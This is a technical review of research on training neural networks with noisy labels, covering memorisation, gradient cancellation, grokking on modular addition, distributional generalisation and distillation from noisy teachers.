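The 2019 runs lasted 200 epochs, but most of the learning had to happen in the first 80, before the learning rate fell to a tenth of its starting value. The learning rates over the remaining 120 epochs add up to only about 5 percent of the total for the first 80. This measure is crude, since a lower rate can also help a network fit its labels better, but it suggests that a network far from fitting its labels at epoch 80 had little chance of fitting them by the end.

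Eighty epochs may be enough. With batches of 128 pictures, they amount to about 15,700 updates. Bathula and Joshi's ResNet-18 reached nearly 100 percent training accuracy at ε = 0.6 in the same number of updates, made over 100 epochs on a smaller training set. Bathula and Joshi used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, whereas Adam rescales the step for each weight separately.

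The optimiser consistently affected training accuracy on MNIST. With SGD, every run reached at least 99.9 percent, typically after 113 to 122 epochs when labels were noisy. With Adam at a constant learning rate, no run with noisy labels reached that level, even when runs at ε = 0.8 and 1.0 were extended to 400 epochs. Those longer runs still memorised about 97.5 percent of the wrong labels. Adam may have lowered the perceptron's training accuracy by a few points, far less than the 60-point shortfall in 2019.

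Bathula and Joshi's main subject offers a way to tell whether a run stopped halfway through memorisation. For each training example, they computed the gradient of the error with respect to the last layer's weights, which shows how that example would change the layer. They then measured how many directions these gradients spread over, using the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ),

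where pₖ is the share of the gradients' total variation that lies along the k-th direction. If all the variation lies along one direction, the effective rank is 1, and if it is spread evenly over 50 directions, it is 50.

The effective rank rose while the networks were memorising and fell once they had fitted the wrong labels. In the ResNet-18, the peak rank averaged 29 with clean labels and 97 at ε = 0.6. At ε = 0.5, the peak came around epoch 52, and about 95 of the 100 examples that contributed most to it were mislabelled. Correctly labelled examples with high losses contributed almost nothing, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the peak.

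This measurement could help explain a 2019 network's low training accuracy if applied to its final weights. An effective rank still near its peak would suggest that the run had stopped during memorisation. This evidence would be weaker at ε = 0.8 than at the noise rates Bathula and Joshi tested, because nobody has established how effective rank rises and falls under such heavy noise.

### Which causes fit the 2019 figures?

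| Network and training pictures | Optimiser | Augmentation | Noise rate (ε) | Final training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, 25,000 from CIFAR-10 | Adam | crops and flips | 0.7–1.0 | 24–58% |
| ResNet-18, 20,000 from CIFAR-10 | SGD | crops and flips | 0.2–0.6 | close to 100% |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | SGD | none | 0.9 | 100% |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | SGD | crops, or fuller augmentation | 0.9 | nearly 100% |
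| Perceptron, 60,000 from MNIST | Adam | none | 0.2–1.0 | 96–99% |
| Perceptron, 60,000 from MNIST | SGD | none | 0.2–1.0 | at least 99.9% |

Only the 2019 runs in the table combine Adam with augmentation, and only they have low training accuracy. In the other experiments, neither Adam nor augmentation alone kept it low. Most likely, heavy noise and augmentation slowed memorisation, and the falling learning rate then stopped it before it was complete. This would also fit training accuracy being lowest at ε = 0.9, where the labels carry no information and the perceptron was also slowest to memorise. But the 2019 runs are also the only ones that use a ResNet-110, and a network with 110 narrow layers may be harder to train on such labels.

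The missing experiment is to train the same ResNet-110 on the same noisy labels without augmentation, for comparison with the original augmented run. A second pair of runs, with and without augmentation, should keep the learning rate high until training accuracy stops rising. All four runs should be repeated several times and scored on the unaugmented training images.

If switching off augmentation were enough to bring training accuracy close to 100 percent, Chen and colleagues would be right about their own set-up. If the longer runs reached that level even with augmentation, the low figures would mostly reflect when training stopped. If training accuracy stayed low in all four cases, the optimiser and network width would be the next things to vary.

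## Can a network learn the true labels while getting most of its training labels wrong?

Chen and colleagues' networks had low training accuracy at ε = 0.8, but they also misclassified four in five new pictures. Two years earlier, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) had obtained far better classifiers from labels of about the same quality. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, they trained networks on datasets with up to 100 random labels for every reliable one, and accuracy on correctly labelled handwritten digits stayed above 90 percent.

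### Diluting a clean dataset

Rolnick and colleagues started with n correctly labelled examples and added αn more, with labels drawn at random from all c classes. The added examples reused the original pictures, so at α = 100 there were about 101 copies of each picture, as in the earlier example of contradictory copies. The signal strength depends only on α:

λ = 1/(1 + α).

The share of correct labels, including random labels that are correct by chance, is λ + (1 − λ)/c. With ten classes and α = 100, this is 10.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for purely random labels.

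The researchers trained standard networks with standard cross-entropy loss and did not try to clean the labels. They tried several learning rates at each noise level and kept the best one. If they chose it using the clean test pictures, the accuracies below are slightly too high.

| Dataset and network | Random labels per clean one (α) | Correct training labels | Clean accuracy | Implied training accuracy |
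|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional network | 100 | 10.9% | 91% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 101-layer ResNet | 10 | 18.2% | 85% | 16.8% |
| ImageNet, 18-layer ResNet | 5 | 16.8% | 70% (top-5) | 12.1% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts a picture as correct if the true class is among the network's five most probable classes, which is much easier than ranking the true class first.

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of network. On MNIST at α = 100, a perceptron without hidden layers reached only 40 percent accuracy, and networks with hidden layers lost accuracy more slowly as noise increased. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet was more robust to noise than convolutional networks with four and six layers. Rolnick and colleagues concluded that larger architectures tend to be more robust. But their comparisons change the kind of network along with its size, and convolutional layers suit images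 even when the labels are clean, so size may not explain the difference.

Random labels seem to do the most harm when their pictures look like the ones the network has to classify. Accuracy fell only about half as much when the researchers diluted CIFAR-10 with randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, and it didn't fall at all when they used randomly labelled white noise.

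### What the training accuracy must have been

Rolnick and colleagues were not chiefly interested in training accuracy, but it can be estimated from clean accuracy. If a network treats its training pictures like new ones, the straight-line relation between clean and noisy accuracy applies. For MNIST at α = 100 it gives

0.0099 × 0.91 + 0.099 ≈ 10.8 percent.

A classifier that always predicted the true label would match 10.9 percent of the training labels, and guessing uniformly at random would match 10 percent. Anyone who saw only the training accuracy would probably conclude that the network had learned nothing.

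The network's training accuracy may have been somewhat higher than 10.8 percent if it memorised which labels happened to be common among the copies of a picture. But it can't have been much higher, because the copies' conflicting labels limit any network to about 15 percent here. For CIFAR-10 at α = 10, the limit is about 27 percent if the copies were identical. So these networks classified most new pictures correctly despite getting most of their training labels wrong, which shows that high training accuracy is not necessary for high clean accuracy.

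### Why random labels cancel out

Rolnick and colleagues explain their results by how the labels in a training batch combine. Each picture of a 7 that is labelled "7" pushes up the score for 7, and each mislabelled one pushes up the score for another digit. The wrong labels are spread over nine digits, so their effects roughly cancel, while the small surplus of correct labels adds up.

The surplus of correct labels in any one batch is tiny. With 128 examples at α = 100, an average of 13.9 labels are correct, compared with 12.8 if all labels were random, and the standard deviation is about 3.5. Many batches will therefore push the network in the wrong direction. Larger batches should help, and in a two-layer convolutional network on MNIST, robustness did improve as the batch size rose from 32 to 256. Rolnick and colleagues say that label noise reduces the effective batch size.

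Small batches usually need low learning rates, so noisy labels should too. On CIFAR-10, a four-layer convolutional network did best with a learning rate of 1 when the labels were clean, but training at that rate became unstable with noisy labels, and the best rate fell as noise increased. A lower rate lets more batches contribute before the weights have moved far, which has much the same effect as a larger batch.

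Rolnick and colleagues also simulated an infinitely large batch. They trained on clean examples, but replaced the cross-entropy with its average over all the labels that the noise could have produced. With ŷₖ for the probability that the network gives class k, this noisy loss is

H_α = −[1/(1 + α)] log ŷ_true − [α/(c(1 + α))] Σₖ log ŷₖ,

averaged over the examples. The first term rewards the true class, and the second is smallest when all classes have equal probability. Under H_α, accuracy on MNIST didn't fall as α increased.

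Their explanation was that more noise makes the gradient smaller without changing its direction. H_α pushes the score of the true class up by λ + (1 − λ)/c − ŷ_true, and the score of every other class k by (1 − λ)/c − ŷₖ. This holds exactly before the network has learned anything, when every ŷₖ is 1/c and these pushes are λ times those from clean labels. Later the directions can differ, because clean labels keep pushing ŷ_true towards 1, while under H_α with α = 100 the push stops once ŷ_true reaches 0.109. The other nine classes then have 0.099 each, so the true class is still the most probable and the prediction is right.

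Cancellation explains how a network can find the true classes among so many wrong labels, but not why it wouldn't go on to memorise those labels. H_α presents every picture with all ten labels in their expected proportions, so there is no particular wrong label to memorise. An ordinary training set does contain particular wrong labels, and once a network can tell individual pictures apart, the effects of those labels no longer have to cancel across pictures.

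### Adding noise is different from replacing correct labels

At α = 10, 82 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels in Rolnick and colleagues' experiment were wrong, about the same share as in Chen and colleagues' 2019 experiment at ε = 0.8. Rolnick and colleagues' ResNet had a clean accuracy of 85 percent, while Chen and colleagues' had 20 percent. The experiments used different networks and training settings, but they also differed in how much correct information the training data contained.

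Chen and colleagues corrupted the labels in a fixed dataset, which left only about 5,000 of their 25,000 training pictures correctly labelled. Rolnick and colleagues diluted their dataset instead, keeping the original labels and adding random ones. If they started from the full CIFAR-10 training set, they had 50,000 reliable labels at every noise level, plus some random labels that were right by chance.

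MNIST has 60,000 training pictures, or about 6,000 per digit. At α = 100, the diluted set has about 66,000 sevens labelled "7" and 60,000 with each wrong label. This lead of 6,000 is about 17 times the standard deviation of the difference between two such counts. Corrupting the original 60,000 labels until only 10.9 percent are right would instead leave about 653 sevens labelled "7" and 594 with each wrong label. The lead would then be only 1.7 standard deviations, so some wrong labels could easily be about as common as the right one.

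Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than adding wrong ones. Their finding that networks can tolerate 100 wrong labels for every right one therefore applies to large datasets, and we should not expect the same result after corrupting 99 percent of the labels in a small one.

Reusing pictures might have helped too, since copies of a picture with contradictory labels are harder to memorise. To test this, Rolnick and colleagues took 2,500 correctly labelled MNIST pictures and put the random labels either on copies of those pictures or on new ones. The results were essentially the same. But MNIST has enough new pictures only up to α = 23, and it is a much easier dataset than CIFAR-10.

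On an easy task, a network can learn the true labels even from a fixed dataset in which most labels are wrong. In *The Effects of Label Errors in Training Data on Model Performance*, Pellegrino, Zhao and Fieguth of the University of Waterloo corrupted the MNIST labels, always changing a selected label to a wrong one. They trained a small convolutional network with dropout for 12 epochs. Its clean accuracy stayed above 95 percent until the noise rate came close to 0.9, then dropped towards zero. With six classes the drop came at about 0.83, and with two classes at 0.5. These noise rates match (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes, which is the rate at which the true label stops being the most common one.

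Pellegrino and colleagues reported losses instead of training accuracies. If the network memorised nothing, the straight-line relation implies a training accuracy of about 19 percent for a clean accuracy of 95 percent at ε = 0.8. The losses suggest that it memorised very little. At ε = 0.9 the training loss was almost exactly ln 10, the value for uniform guessing, and memorising labels would have reduced it. The test loss was also below the training loss at lower noise rates, but this is weaker evidence because only the test labels were clean.

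The Waterloo researchers described their network as small, but it had 1.2 million weights, nearly twice as many as Baygorrea and Gomes's perceptron, which memorised 96 percent of the wrong MNIST labels at ε = 0.8. That perceptron only began to memorise around epoch 10 to 12, which is when the Waterloo runs ended. Short training and dropout probably explain why the Waterloo network memorised so little.

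### A task with a known rule

It is hard to say exactly what a network trained on photographs has learned, so Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) used modular addition in *To Grok or Not to Grok*. This works like adding hours on a clock, so with 97 hours, 90 + 10 = 3. The network gets two numbers from 0 to 96 and must choose their sum from 97 classes. The researchers trained it on half of the 97² = 9,409 possible pairs and tested it on the rest, where guessing would be right about 1 percent of the time.

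The researchers replaced 35 percent of the training labels with random ones from all 97 classes, so about 34.6 percent of all training labels were wrong. This label noise is mild compared with the experiments above, but here one can look for the rule inside the network. The network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons, each of which squares its input. It trained for 2,000 steps on squared error instead of cross-entropy, using the whole training set at every step.

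Without weight decay, both training and clean accuracy came close to 100 percent. The network had learned to add and also memorised the wrong sums. With weight decay set to 15, clean accuracy was still 100 percent, but training accuracy was only about 65 percent, because the network gave the correct sum for the mislabelled examples as well. A setting of 15 is very strong, since it normally shrinks every weight by 15 percent per step with the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of 0.01.

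Doshi and colleagues call these outcomes phases and define them by cut-offs. At 35 percent corruption, they are:

| Phase | Training accuracy | Clean accuracy | Prediction for mislabelled training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | mostly the wrong label |
| Partial inversion | 70% to 90% | at least 90% | sometimes the wrong label, otherwise the correct sum |
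| Full inversion | below 70% | at least 90% | the correct sum |
| Memorisation | at least 90% | below 90% | the wrong label |

"Inversion" means that clean accuracy is higher than training accuracy, the reverse of the usual order. A weight decay of 5 gave partial inversion. The network memorised the training data when there were too few examples or too much noise. Too much regularisation could ruin both accuracies. At a weight decay of 20, the network learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

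Training accuracy is therefore a poor guide to clean accuracy on this task. A network that has learned the rule can score 65 or 100 percent on its training labels, and one that has only memorised the labels also scores 100 percent. With regularisation, some networks first reached high accuracy on both the training and test sets, then unlearned the wrong labels, and their training accuracy suddenly fell to the share of labels that were correct.

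These results depend on the training method. Doshi and colleagues found that cross-entropy needs much more regularisation than squared error and gives inversion only in a narrow range of weight decay. They also obtained full inversion on MNIST with cross-entropy and weight decay, but dropout reduced both training and clean accuracy there. Smaller batches strengthened inversion on modular addition, although Rolnick and colleagues had found larger batches more robust. Both findings can be true if large batches help a network find the rule and the randomness of small batches makes it harder to memorise exceptions.

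Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, found similar outcomes when training with cross-entropy on four-fifths of the table, with 10 percent of the labels random. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training data and its clean accuracy was zero. With weight decay of 10⁻⁴ it learned both the rule and the wrong labels, at 5 × 10⁻⁴ it learned only the rule, and at 10⁻³ it failed to learn.

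They also proved a version of gradient cancellation for this task. While the weights are small, random labels multiply the part of the gradient that leads to the rule by 1 − p, where p is the share of labels redrawn from all classes. The remaining error averages to zero over random choices of training examples and labels. The same factor appears in Rolnick and colleagues' argument, since 1 − p is the signal strength λ.

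### Which neurons carry the rule?

A network can do modular addition with waves. Each hidden neuron has one set of weights for the first number, m, and another for the second, n. Suppose that both sets follow cosine waves of the same frequency. The neuron adds the two values and squares the result, which produces the product of the two cosines. By a standard identity, this product contains a wave that depends only on m + n. The output weights follow a wave of the same frequency, so the neuron's contribution to the score of answer q includes

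cos(2πσ(m + n − q)/97),

where σ is the frequency. This equals 1 for the correct answer whatever the frequency. For a wrong answer, its value varies with the frequency, and over many neurons the values cancel. The unwanted terms from squaring cancel as well if the waves start at random positions.

Neurons that carry the rule should therefore have periodic weights. Doshi and colleagues measured this with the inverse participation ratio (IPR). With aⱼ for the strength of frequency j in a set of weights,

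IPR = Σⱼ aⱼ⁴ / (Σⱼ aⱼ²)².

The IPR is 1/97 when all frequencies are equally strong and increases as fewer of them dominate. In the coexistence phase, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low IPR. The low-IPR group shrank as weight decay increased and almost disappeared in full inversion.

This correlation doesn't prove that the groups have different functions, so Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time from a network in the coexistence phase. When they removed the neurons with the lowest IPR first, accuracy on the mislabelled training examples fell while clean accuracy stayed high, and overall training accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent. When they removed the neurons with the highest IPR first, clean accuracy fell, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. In this network, mostly separate neurons stored the rule and the exceptions, and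 removing the neurons that stored the exceptions lowered training accuracy without harming generalisation.

Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest why weight decay has a similar effect. Weight decay shrank most neurons to almost nothing, and the few that grew were strongly periodic. Correctly labelled examples drove almost all of this growth.

### Rules hidden by memorised labels

A network may also learn a rule without using it in its predictions. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on half of the addition table modulo 113, with up to 80 percent of the labels wrong. The networks used the standard ReLU activation and trained for up to 200,000 passes through the data. Large networks fitted all the labels, and they did badly on new sums when many labels were wrong.

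Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. Even at 80 percent noise, clean accuracy could rise to nearly 100 percent without further training. The deleted frequencies, used as a separate network, mainly reproduced the wrong labels.

Removing whole neurons worked much less well. In ReLU networks with heavy noise, the same neuron often held part of the rule and part of the memorised noise, so the separation that Doshi and colleagues found isn't general. In a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer. Clean accuracy rose from 76.8 to 87.8 percent, and accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100 to 36.8 percent.

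*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) includes a control that tests whether the filter itself supplies the answer, since using it requires knowing that the solution consists of waves. Networks trained on 30 percent of the table for addition modulo 97, with 30 percent of those labels wrong, had a clean accuracy of 0.4 percent, which is below chance. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with ideal waves with that neuron's main frequency and timing, and clean accuracy rose to 95.8 percent, averaged over 15 runs. The same procedure on random weights gave only about 1 percent, so the frequencies and timings must have come from training, although extracting them took knowledge of the task.

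Liu and Lu also reported that networks fit wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones at the very start of training, which seems to contradict the finding that the true class comes first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a peculiarity of addition. Two correct sums with the same first number, such as 5 + 8 and 5 + 20, never have the same answer, so they can't reinforce each other, but a random label sometimes matches the label of another sum that shares a number. If a fraction p of the labels are wrong, a mislabelled example shares a number and a label with about two others in the full table on average, while a correct one does so with only about 2p. Pictures that look alike, by contrast, usually have the same true label.

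Liu and Lu saw the same order on MNIST, but the evidence there is weak. After one update at 5 percent noise, their network matched 10.9 percent of the wrong labels and 2.9 percent of the correct ones. If wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine incorrect digits, a network that is right 2.9 percent of the time will match (1 − 0.029)/9 = 10.8 percent of them by chance, so the network could have produced these figures without memorising any labels. By the second update, it matched 46 percent of the correct labels and 6 percent of the wrong ones.

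Image networks that have memorised wrong labels also keep information about the true classes. Si, Cui and colleagues (*Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?*, 2025) found that moderate label noise mostly affects the minor directions of a network's weight matrices, while the main ones stay close to those learned from clean labels. For each class, Ketha and Ramaswamy (*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2025) found the main directions of the hidden-layer outputs over all training pictures with that label, right or wrong. They then assigned a new picture to the class whose directions its outputs fitted best.

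With about 72 percent of MNIST labels changed, a perceptron's own clean accuracy was 34 percent, but this method reached more than 80 percent using the perceptron's later layers. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, a convolutional network's own clean accuracy was 25 percent, and the method reached about 75 percent. Some of the gain comes from the method, which averages out much of the noise by pooling thousands of labels per class. The network contributes too, since hidden layers often gave better results than the raw pixels. But for the MNIST perceptron, stopping training early worked better than this method, with a clean accuracy above 90 percent.

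## When does a network copy the noise instead of predicting the true label?

In 2019, Chen and colleagues trained networks whose predictions were spread across the classes in roughly the proportions given by the noise transition matrix T. Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on labels of about the same quality, but these networks predicted the true class. Both groups trained image classifiers with cross-entropy and did not clean the labels. The difference seems to depend on whether a network combines many labels to reach a prediction or repeats a single one.

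### The largest probability and the random draw

With ten classes and ε = 0.7, a network that has learned the noisy probabilities exactly assigns a probability of 0.3 to "cat" and about 0.078 to each other class when shown a clear picture of a cat. The true class still has the highest probability, so the network always predicts it, and its clean accuracy is 100 percent.

A sampler, which in effect draws its prediction at random from the same ten probabilities, has a clean accuracy of only 30 percent.

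| Ten classes, ε = 0.7 | Largest probability | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 30% |
| Noisy test accuracy | 30% | 14.4% |
| Agreement between two independently trained networks | 100% | 14.4% |

Cross-entropy, averaged over many pictures of the same kind, is lowest when the network learns the probability of each label. *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (2022) states the general result that the best possible model's probabilities exactly match the distribution of the noisy labels.

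Such a network predicts the right labels with the wrong confidence. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that the noisy probabilities are not calibrated to the clean labels. Here the network would give "cat" a probability of 0.3 while being right every time. If the noise rate is known, subtracting (1 − λ)/c from the probability and then dividing by λ corrects this, turning 0.3 into 1.

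This result averages the loss over all the labels that pictures of this kind could have had, but a training set normally contains each photograph once, with one label. For that photograph, the observed share is 1 for the given label and 0 for the others. A network whose training loss reaches zero outputs those ones and zeros on the training set, rather than the 0.3.

### From memorised labels to new pictures

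After a network memorises its training labels, its prediction for a new picture depends on how it fills in the space between the training pictures. The simplest way to do this is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new picture the label of the most similar training picture. Its training accuracy is 100 percent, because each training picture is most similar to itself. If the picture most similar to a new cat is always another cat, the rule's predictions follow T, because the rule is deterministic and all the randomness comes from the labels it copies.

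If the 100 most similar pictures vote on a cat picture's label instead, then at ε = 0.7 "cat" gets 30 votes on average and every other class gets about 7.8. This lead is almost four standard deviations, so the vote is wrong for fewer than one picture in a thousand. Training accuracy falls to about 30 percent because a training picture's own label is now only one of the 100 votes.

Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation*, proved that one simple kind of neural network behaves like the nearest-neighbour rule. The network has two layers and unlimited width, its input is a single number, and its labels are +1 and −1. If training finds the smallest weights that fit every label, the network's output joins the training points with straight lines. Between a +1 and a −1, the line crosses zero halfway, so a new point gets the label of the nearer training point. Without the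 condition that the weights be as small as possible, a network could fit each label with a very narrow spike and output a constant everywhere else, so memorised labels would hardly ever affect new inputs.

A classifier can fit every training label without copying the noise in its predictions on new inputs. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) proves that all classifiers that fit every label store the same amount of label noise but differ in how much of it they "express", meaning how much it affects predictions on new inputs. To measure expression, Nikolaou imagines retraining the classifier on many fresh samples and recording its prediction for the same new input each time. If the prediction never changes, the wrong labels in any particular sample made no difference to it.

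Nikolaou compared five methods on a two-class task with 4,096 training examples, about 15 percent of them mislabelled. Only one of the 17 input features was relevant. All five methods fitted practically every training label. On new examples with noisy labels, the nearest-neighbour rule's error was 12.5 percentage points above the lowest possible error. The excess was only 0.5 points for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 0.1 points for a rule that Nikolaou built for the purpose. This last rule looks up the label of any input it has seen before, and otherwise takes a majority vote among training examples with the same value of the relevant feature. The rule is contrived, and none of the five methods is a neural network, so these results don't show what ordinary networks do.

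### Distributional generalisation

Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks which fit every label usually copy the noise. When they mislabelled 30 percent of the dogs in CIFAR-10 as cats and trained a ResNet to fit every label, the network classified roughly 30 percent of the test set's dogs as cats. The Bayes classifier would classify none of them as cats, because "dog" is still the more common label for a dog.

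In another version, the only labels were "animal" and "object", and the researchers labelled 30 percent of cats as objects, which made just 3 percent of all labels wrong. A WideResNet (a ResNet with wider layers) trained on these labels classified roughly 30 percent of new cats as objects, but its classification of other animals was largely unaffected. The labels didn't identify which animals were cats, so the network must have learned to treat cats as a group.

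The researchers also mislabelled examples of one class as another with probability p, which they varied from 0 to 1. The Bayes classifier would never copy this mistake when p is below 0.5 and would always copy it when p is above 0.5. The network copied it at a rate close to p across the whole range. This is good evidence for sampler behaviour, because if the network had even roughly predicted the most common label, the rate would have risen more sharply around p = 0.5.

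Nakkiran and Bansal call the general idea distributional generalisation. It extends ordinary generalisation, which compares only the error rate on training pictures and new ones, to many other statistics, such as how often a picture shows a dog and the network calls it a cat. Formally, every function t(x, prediction) in a chosen family, with values between 0 and 1, must have about the same average on the training set as on new pictures. A network that fits every label reproduces the noisy labels on its training set, so its predictions on new pictures should be distributed like noisy labels too.

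This can't hold for every possible function, because it would then have to hold for individual pictures. The researchers' Feature Calibration conjecture therefore restricts the functions to those that depend on the picture only through a group L(x) that the network could learn. A grouping qualifies if the same kind of network, trained on the same number of pictures labelled by group, identifies the group of a new picture with probability at least 1 − δ. The conjecture is that

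(L(x), prediction) and (L(x), noisy label)

then have nearly the same distribution on new pictures. More precisely, the probabilities that they give to any event differ by at most δ.

If the groups are the true classes, this amounts to the 2019 claim that predictions on new pictures follow T. But it can also apply to other groups and to labels without noise. For example, about 22.4 percent of the dogs in ImageNet are terriers, and AlexNet classified 20.9 percent of dogs as terriers, even though its overall accuracy was only 56.5 percent and it was often wrong about which dogs were terriers.

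The conjecture applies only to classifiers that fit their whole training set. In the experiment with cats and objects, a ResNet stopped early in training didn't copy the noise, because it hadn't labelled 30 percent of the training cats as objects either. A plain perceptron failed because it can't reliably tell cats from dogs even with correct labels. Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for the nearest-neighbour rule, provided that the training pictures nearest to new pictures are a representative sample, but they had only experimental evidence for neural networks.

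Cross-entropy probably doesn't cause this behaviour, even though it rewards matching the noisy probabilities. The researchers looked only at which class each network predicted, not at its probabilities, and they saw the same behaviour in decision trees and kernel machines trained without cross-entropy. A better guess, which the researchers also make, is that these methods are local in the way that the nearest-neighbour rule is.

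They also noticed that two networks trained on separate data agree with each other on new pictures about as often as either agrees with the given labels. The table above gives this result for samplers, with both rates at 14.4 percent when ε = 0.7. Classifiers that always predict the true class would agree with each other 100 percent of the time and with the given labels 30 percent of the time. Nikolaou proves that the two rates are exactly equal for the nearest-neighbour rule and differ for classifiers that fit the noise harmlessly. We can therefore look for sampler behaviour by comparing the two rates, without knowing any true labels. High agreement between networks is not enough on its own, since two networks that label every picture "cat" also agree perfectly.

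### Why samplers make good teachers

Kaplun and colleagues proved that a sampler's clean accuracy can't get much above 1 − ε, however much data it has. They also showed that copying the noise can take far less data than predicting the true label. Suppose all examples are identical and 51 percent of them carry label A. A method that looks at one example and repeats its label will output A in 51 percent of training runs, which makes it a perfect sampler. Learning that A is more common takes on the order of 1/0.02² = 2,500 examples.

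Samplers are nevertheless useful for labelling data. Let γ be the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the noisy probability of the right label and that of the wrong one. Kaplun and colleagues proved for two classes that if one trains

k ≥ 16 ln(3/η)/γ²

samplers, each on its own large enough sample, then the expected clean error of their majority vote is at most η.

The proof has two steps. First, a good sampler must keep the right label in the majority for nearly all inputs. If it reversed the majority on a share s of inputs, its output distribution would differ from the noisy one by at least sγ, and a good sampler is closer than that unless s is tiny. Second, for a given input, the k predictions behave like k independent draws in which the right label is more likely. A large enough vote gives the right label because the random part of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√k while the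 gap γ stays the same, so k has to grow with 1/γ².

With two classes and 30 percent of labels wrong, γ is 0.4, and the theorem guarantees a clean error of at most 1 percent with about 570 samplers. This bound is conservative, since about 30 would be enough if every sampler followed the noisy proportions exactly and independently.

Running many networks on every picture takes a lot of computation, so Kaplun and colleagues used knowledge distillation, in which the networks act as teachers. They label a large set of new pictures, and a single student network trains on those labels. The labels can come from the teachers' majority vote or from one teacher picked at random for each picture. A random teacher's labels are about as noisy as the original ones, but there can be far more of them.

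They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent label noise of the kind that mislabels cats as dogs. The teachers were ResNet-18s, and the students trained on CIFAR-5m, which contains five million images that resemble those in CIFAR-10.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| One teacher | 81.3% |
| Majority vote of ten teachers | 87.8% |
| Student of one teacher | 86.8% |
| Student of ten teachers, labels from a random teacher | 90.0% |
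| Student of ten teachers, labels from the majority vote | 90.2% |

The student of a single teacher is the most surprising case, because it scored 5.5 points higher than the network that supplied all its labels. The mistakes the teacher copied were probably scattered among the new pictures, much as the original noise had been. With five million pictures, memorising them all would be hard, and the student would get better results by learning what similar pictures have in common.

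The vote of ten teachers removed only part of the noise. Ten teachers trained on clean labels reached 93.4 percent. The researchers had found that letting the teachers share training pictures worked better in practice, but the teachers then also share wrong labels, so their votes lack the independence that the theorem requires.

Nakkiran and Bansal had seen a related effect with ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. A student trained on a teacher's labels did about as well as one trained on the true labels, as long as the student had at most half as many training pictures as the teacher.

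### How more data turns copying into voting

A single network can also average over labels if it has more examples than it can fit individually. Pengfei Chen, the 2019 paper's first author, worked this out with other colleagues in the 2020 follow-up, published at AAAI in 2021. Their main theorem, mentioned earlier, is that if the noise is diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry of T is the largest in its row, the classifier with the best noisy accuracy also has the best clean accuracy.

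The proof is short. Let πᵢ be the share of pictures in class i and Cᵢⱼ the share of those that the classifier assigns to class j. On new pictures, the noise is independent of the prediction once the true class is fixed, so

noisy accuracy = Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ TᵢⱼCᵢⱼ.

For each i, the values Cᵢⱼ sum to 1 across all j, so the inner sum is a weighted average of row i of T. This average can't exceed the largest entry in the row, Tᵢᵢ, and equals it only if all the weight is on the true class. The highest possible noisy accuracy is therefore 1 − ε, and only a classifier that always predicts the true class reaches it.

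The same equation shows how much a shortfall in noisy accuracy matters:

clean error ≤ (1 − ε − noisy accuracy)/(smallest gap Tᵢᵢ − Tᵢⱼ).

Under symmetric noise, every gap equals λ and the two sides are equal, which is the straight-line relation again.

The theorem is about accuracy over the whole noisy distribution, whereas a network in training maximises accuracy on a finite set. To connect them, Chen and colleagues used a classical bound based on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that a type of classifier can label in every possible way. With m training examples, noisy accuracy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no further below training accuracy than

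√(8[d(ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)]/m).

This bound approaches zero as m grows. But if a network can fit any labels on its training set, d is at least m. At d = m the bound is more than 3, which is useless because accuracies can't differ by more than 1. The argument therefore holds only for networks trained on far more examples than they could memorise.

This reasoning underlies Chen and colleagues' three regimes. With very few examples, clean accuracy is low and erratic. With more examples, the network can still fit every label, and its predictions follow T. With enough examples, it can no longer fit the noise, so its highest possible training accuracy approaches 1 − ε. A network that reaches this maximum has a clean accuracy close to 100 percent.

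They checked this on two artificial datasets of points on a plane. The two classes form rings in one dataset and interlocking crescents in the other. They mislabelled 30 percent of one class and 20 percent of the other, so ε = 0.25 if the classes are equally common. The network was a perceptron with two hidden layers of 32 units each and about 1,200 weights. They trained it for up to 20,000 steps, repeated each run ten times and tested on 10,000 correctly labelled points.

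In the middle regime, training accuracy was about 100 percent and clean accuracy was about 75 percent. As the researchers added training points, training accuracy fell towards 75 percent and clean accuracy rose towards 100 percent. With the same network, noise rate and training method, lower training accuracy went with better generalisation. Much larger networks trained on Rolnick and colleagues' diluted datasets were in a similar position.

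An ordinary image dataset is too small to keep a network from copying the noise. Chen and colleagues trained a WideResNet for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, then compared its clean accuracy at the final epoch with its clean accuracy at the epoch that scored best on 5,000 noisy validation images.

| Noise rate (ε) | Sampler (1 − ε) | Last epoch | Epoch chosen on noisy validation |
|---|---|---|---|
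| 0.2 | 80% | 86.3% | 93.6% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 74.2% | 90.1% |
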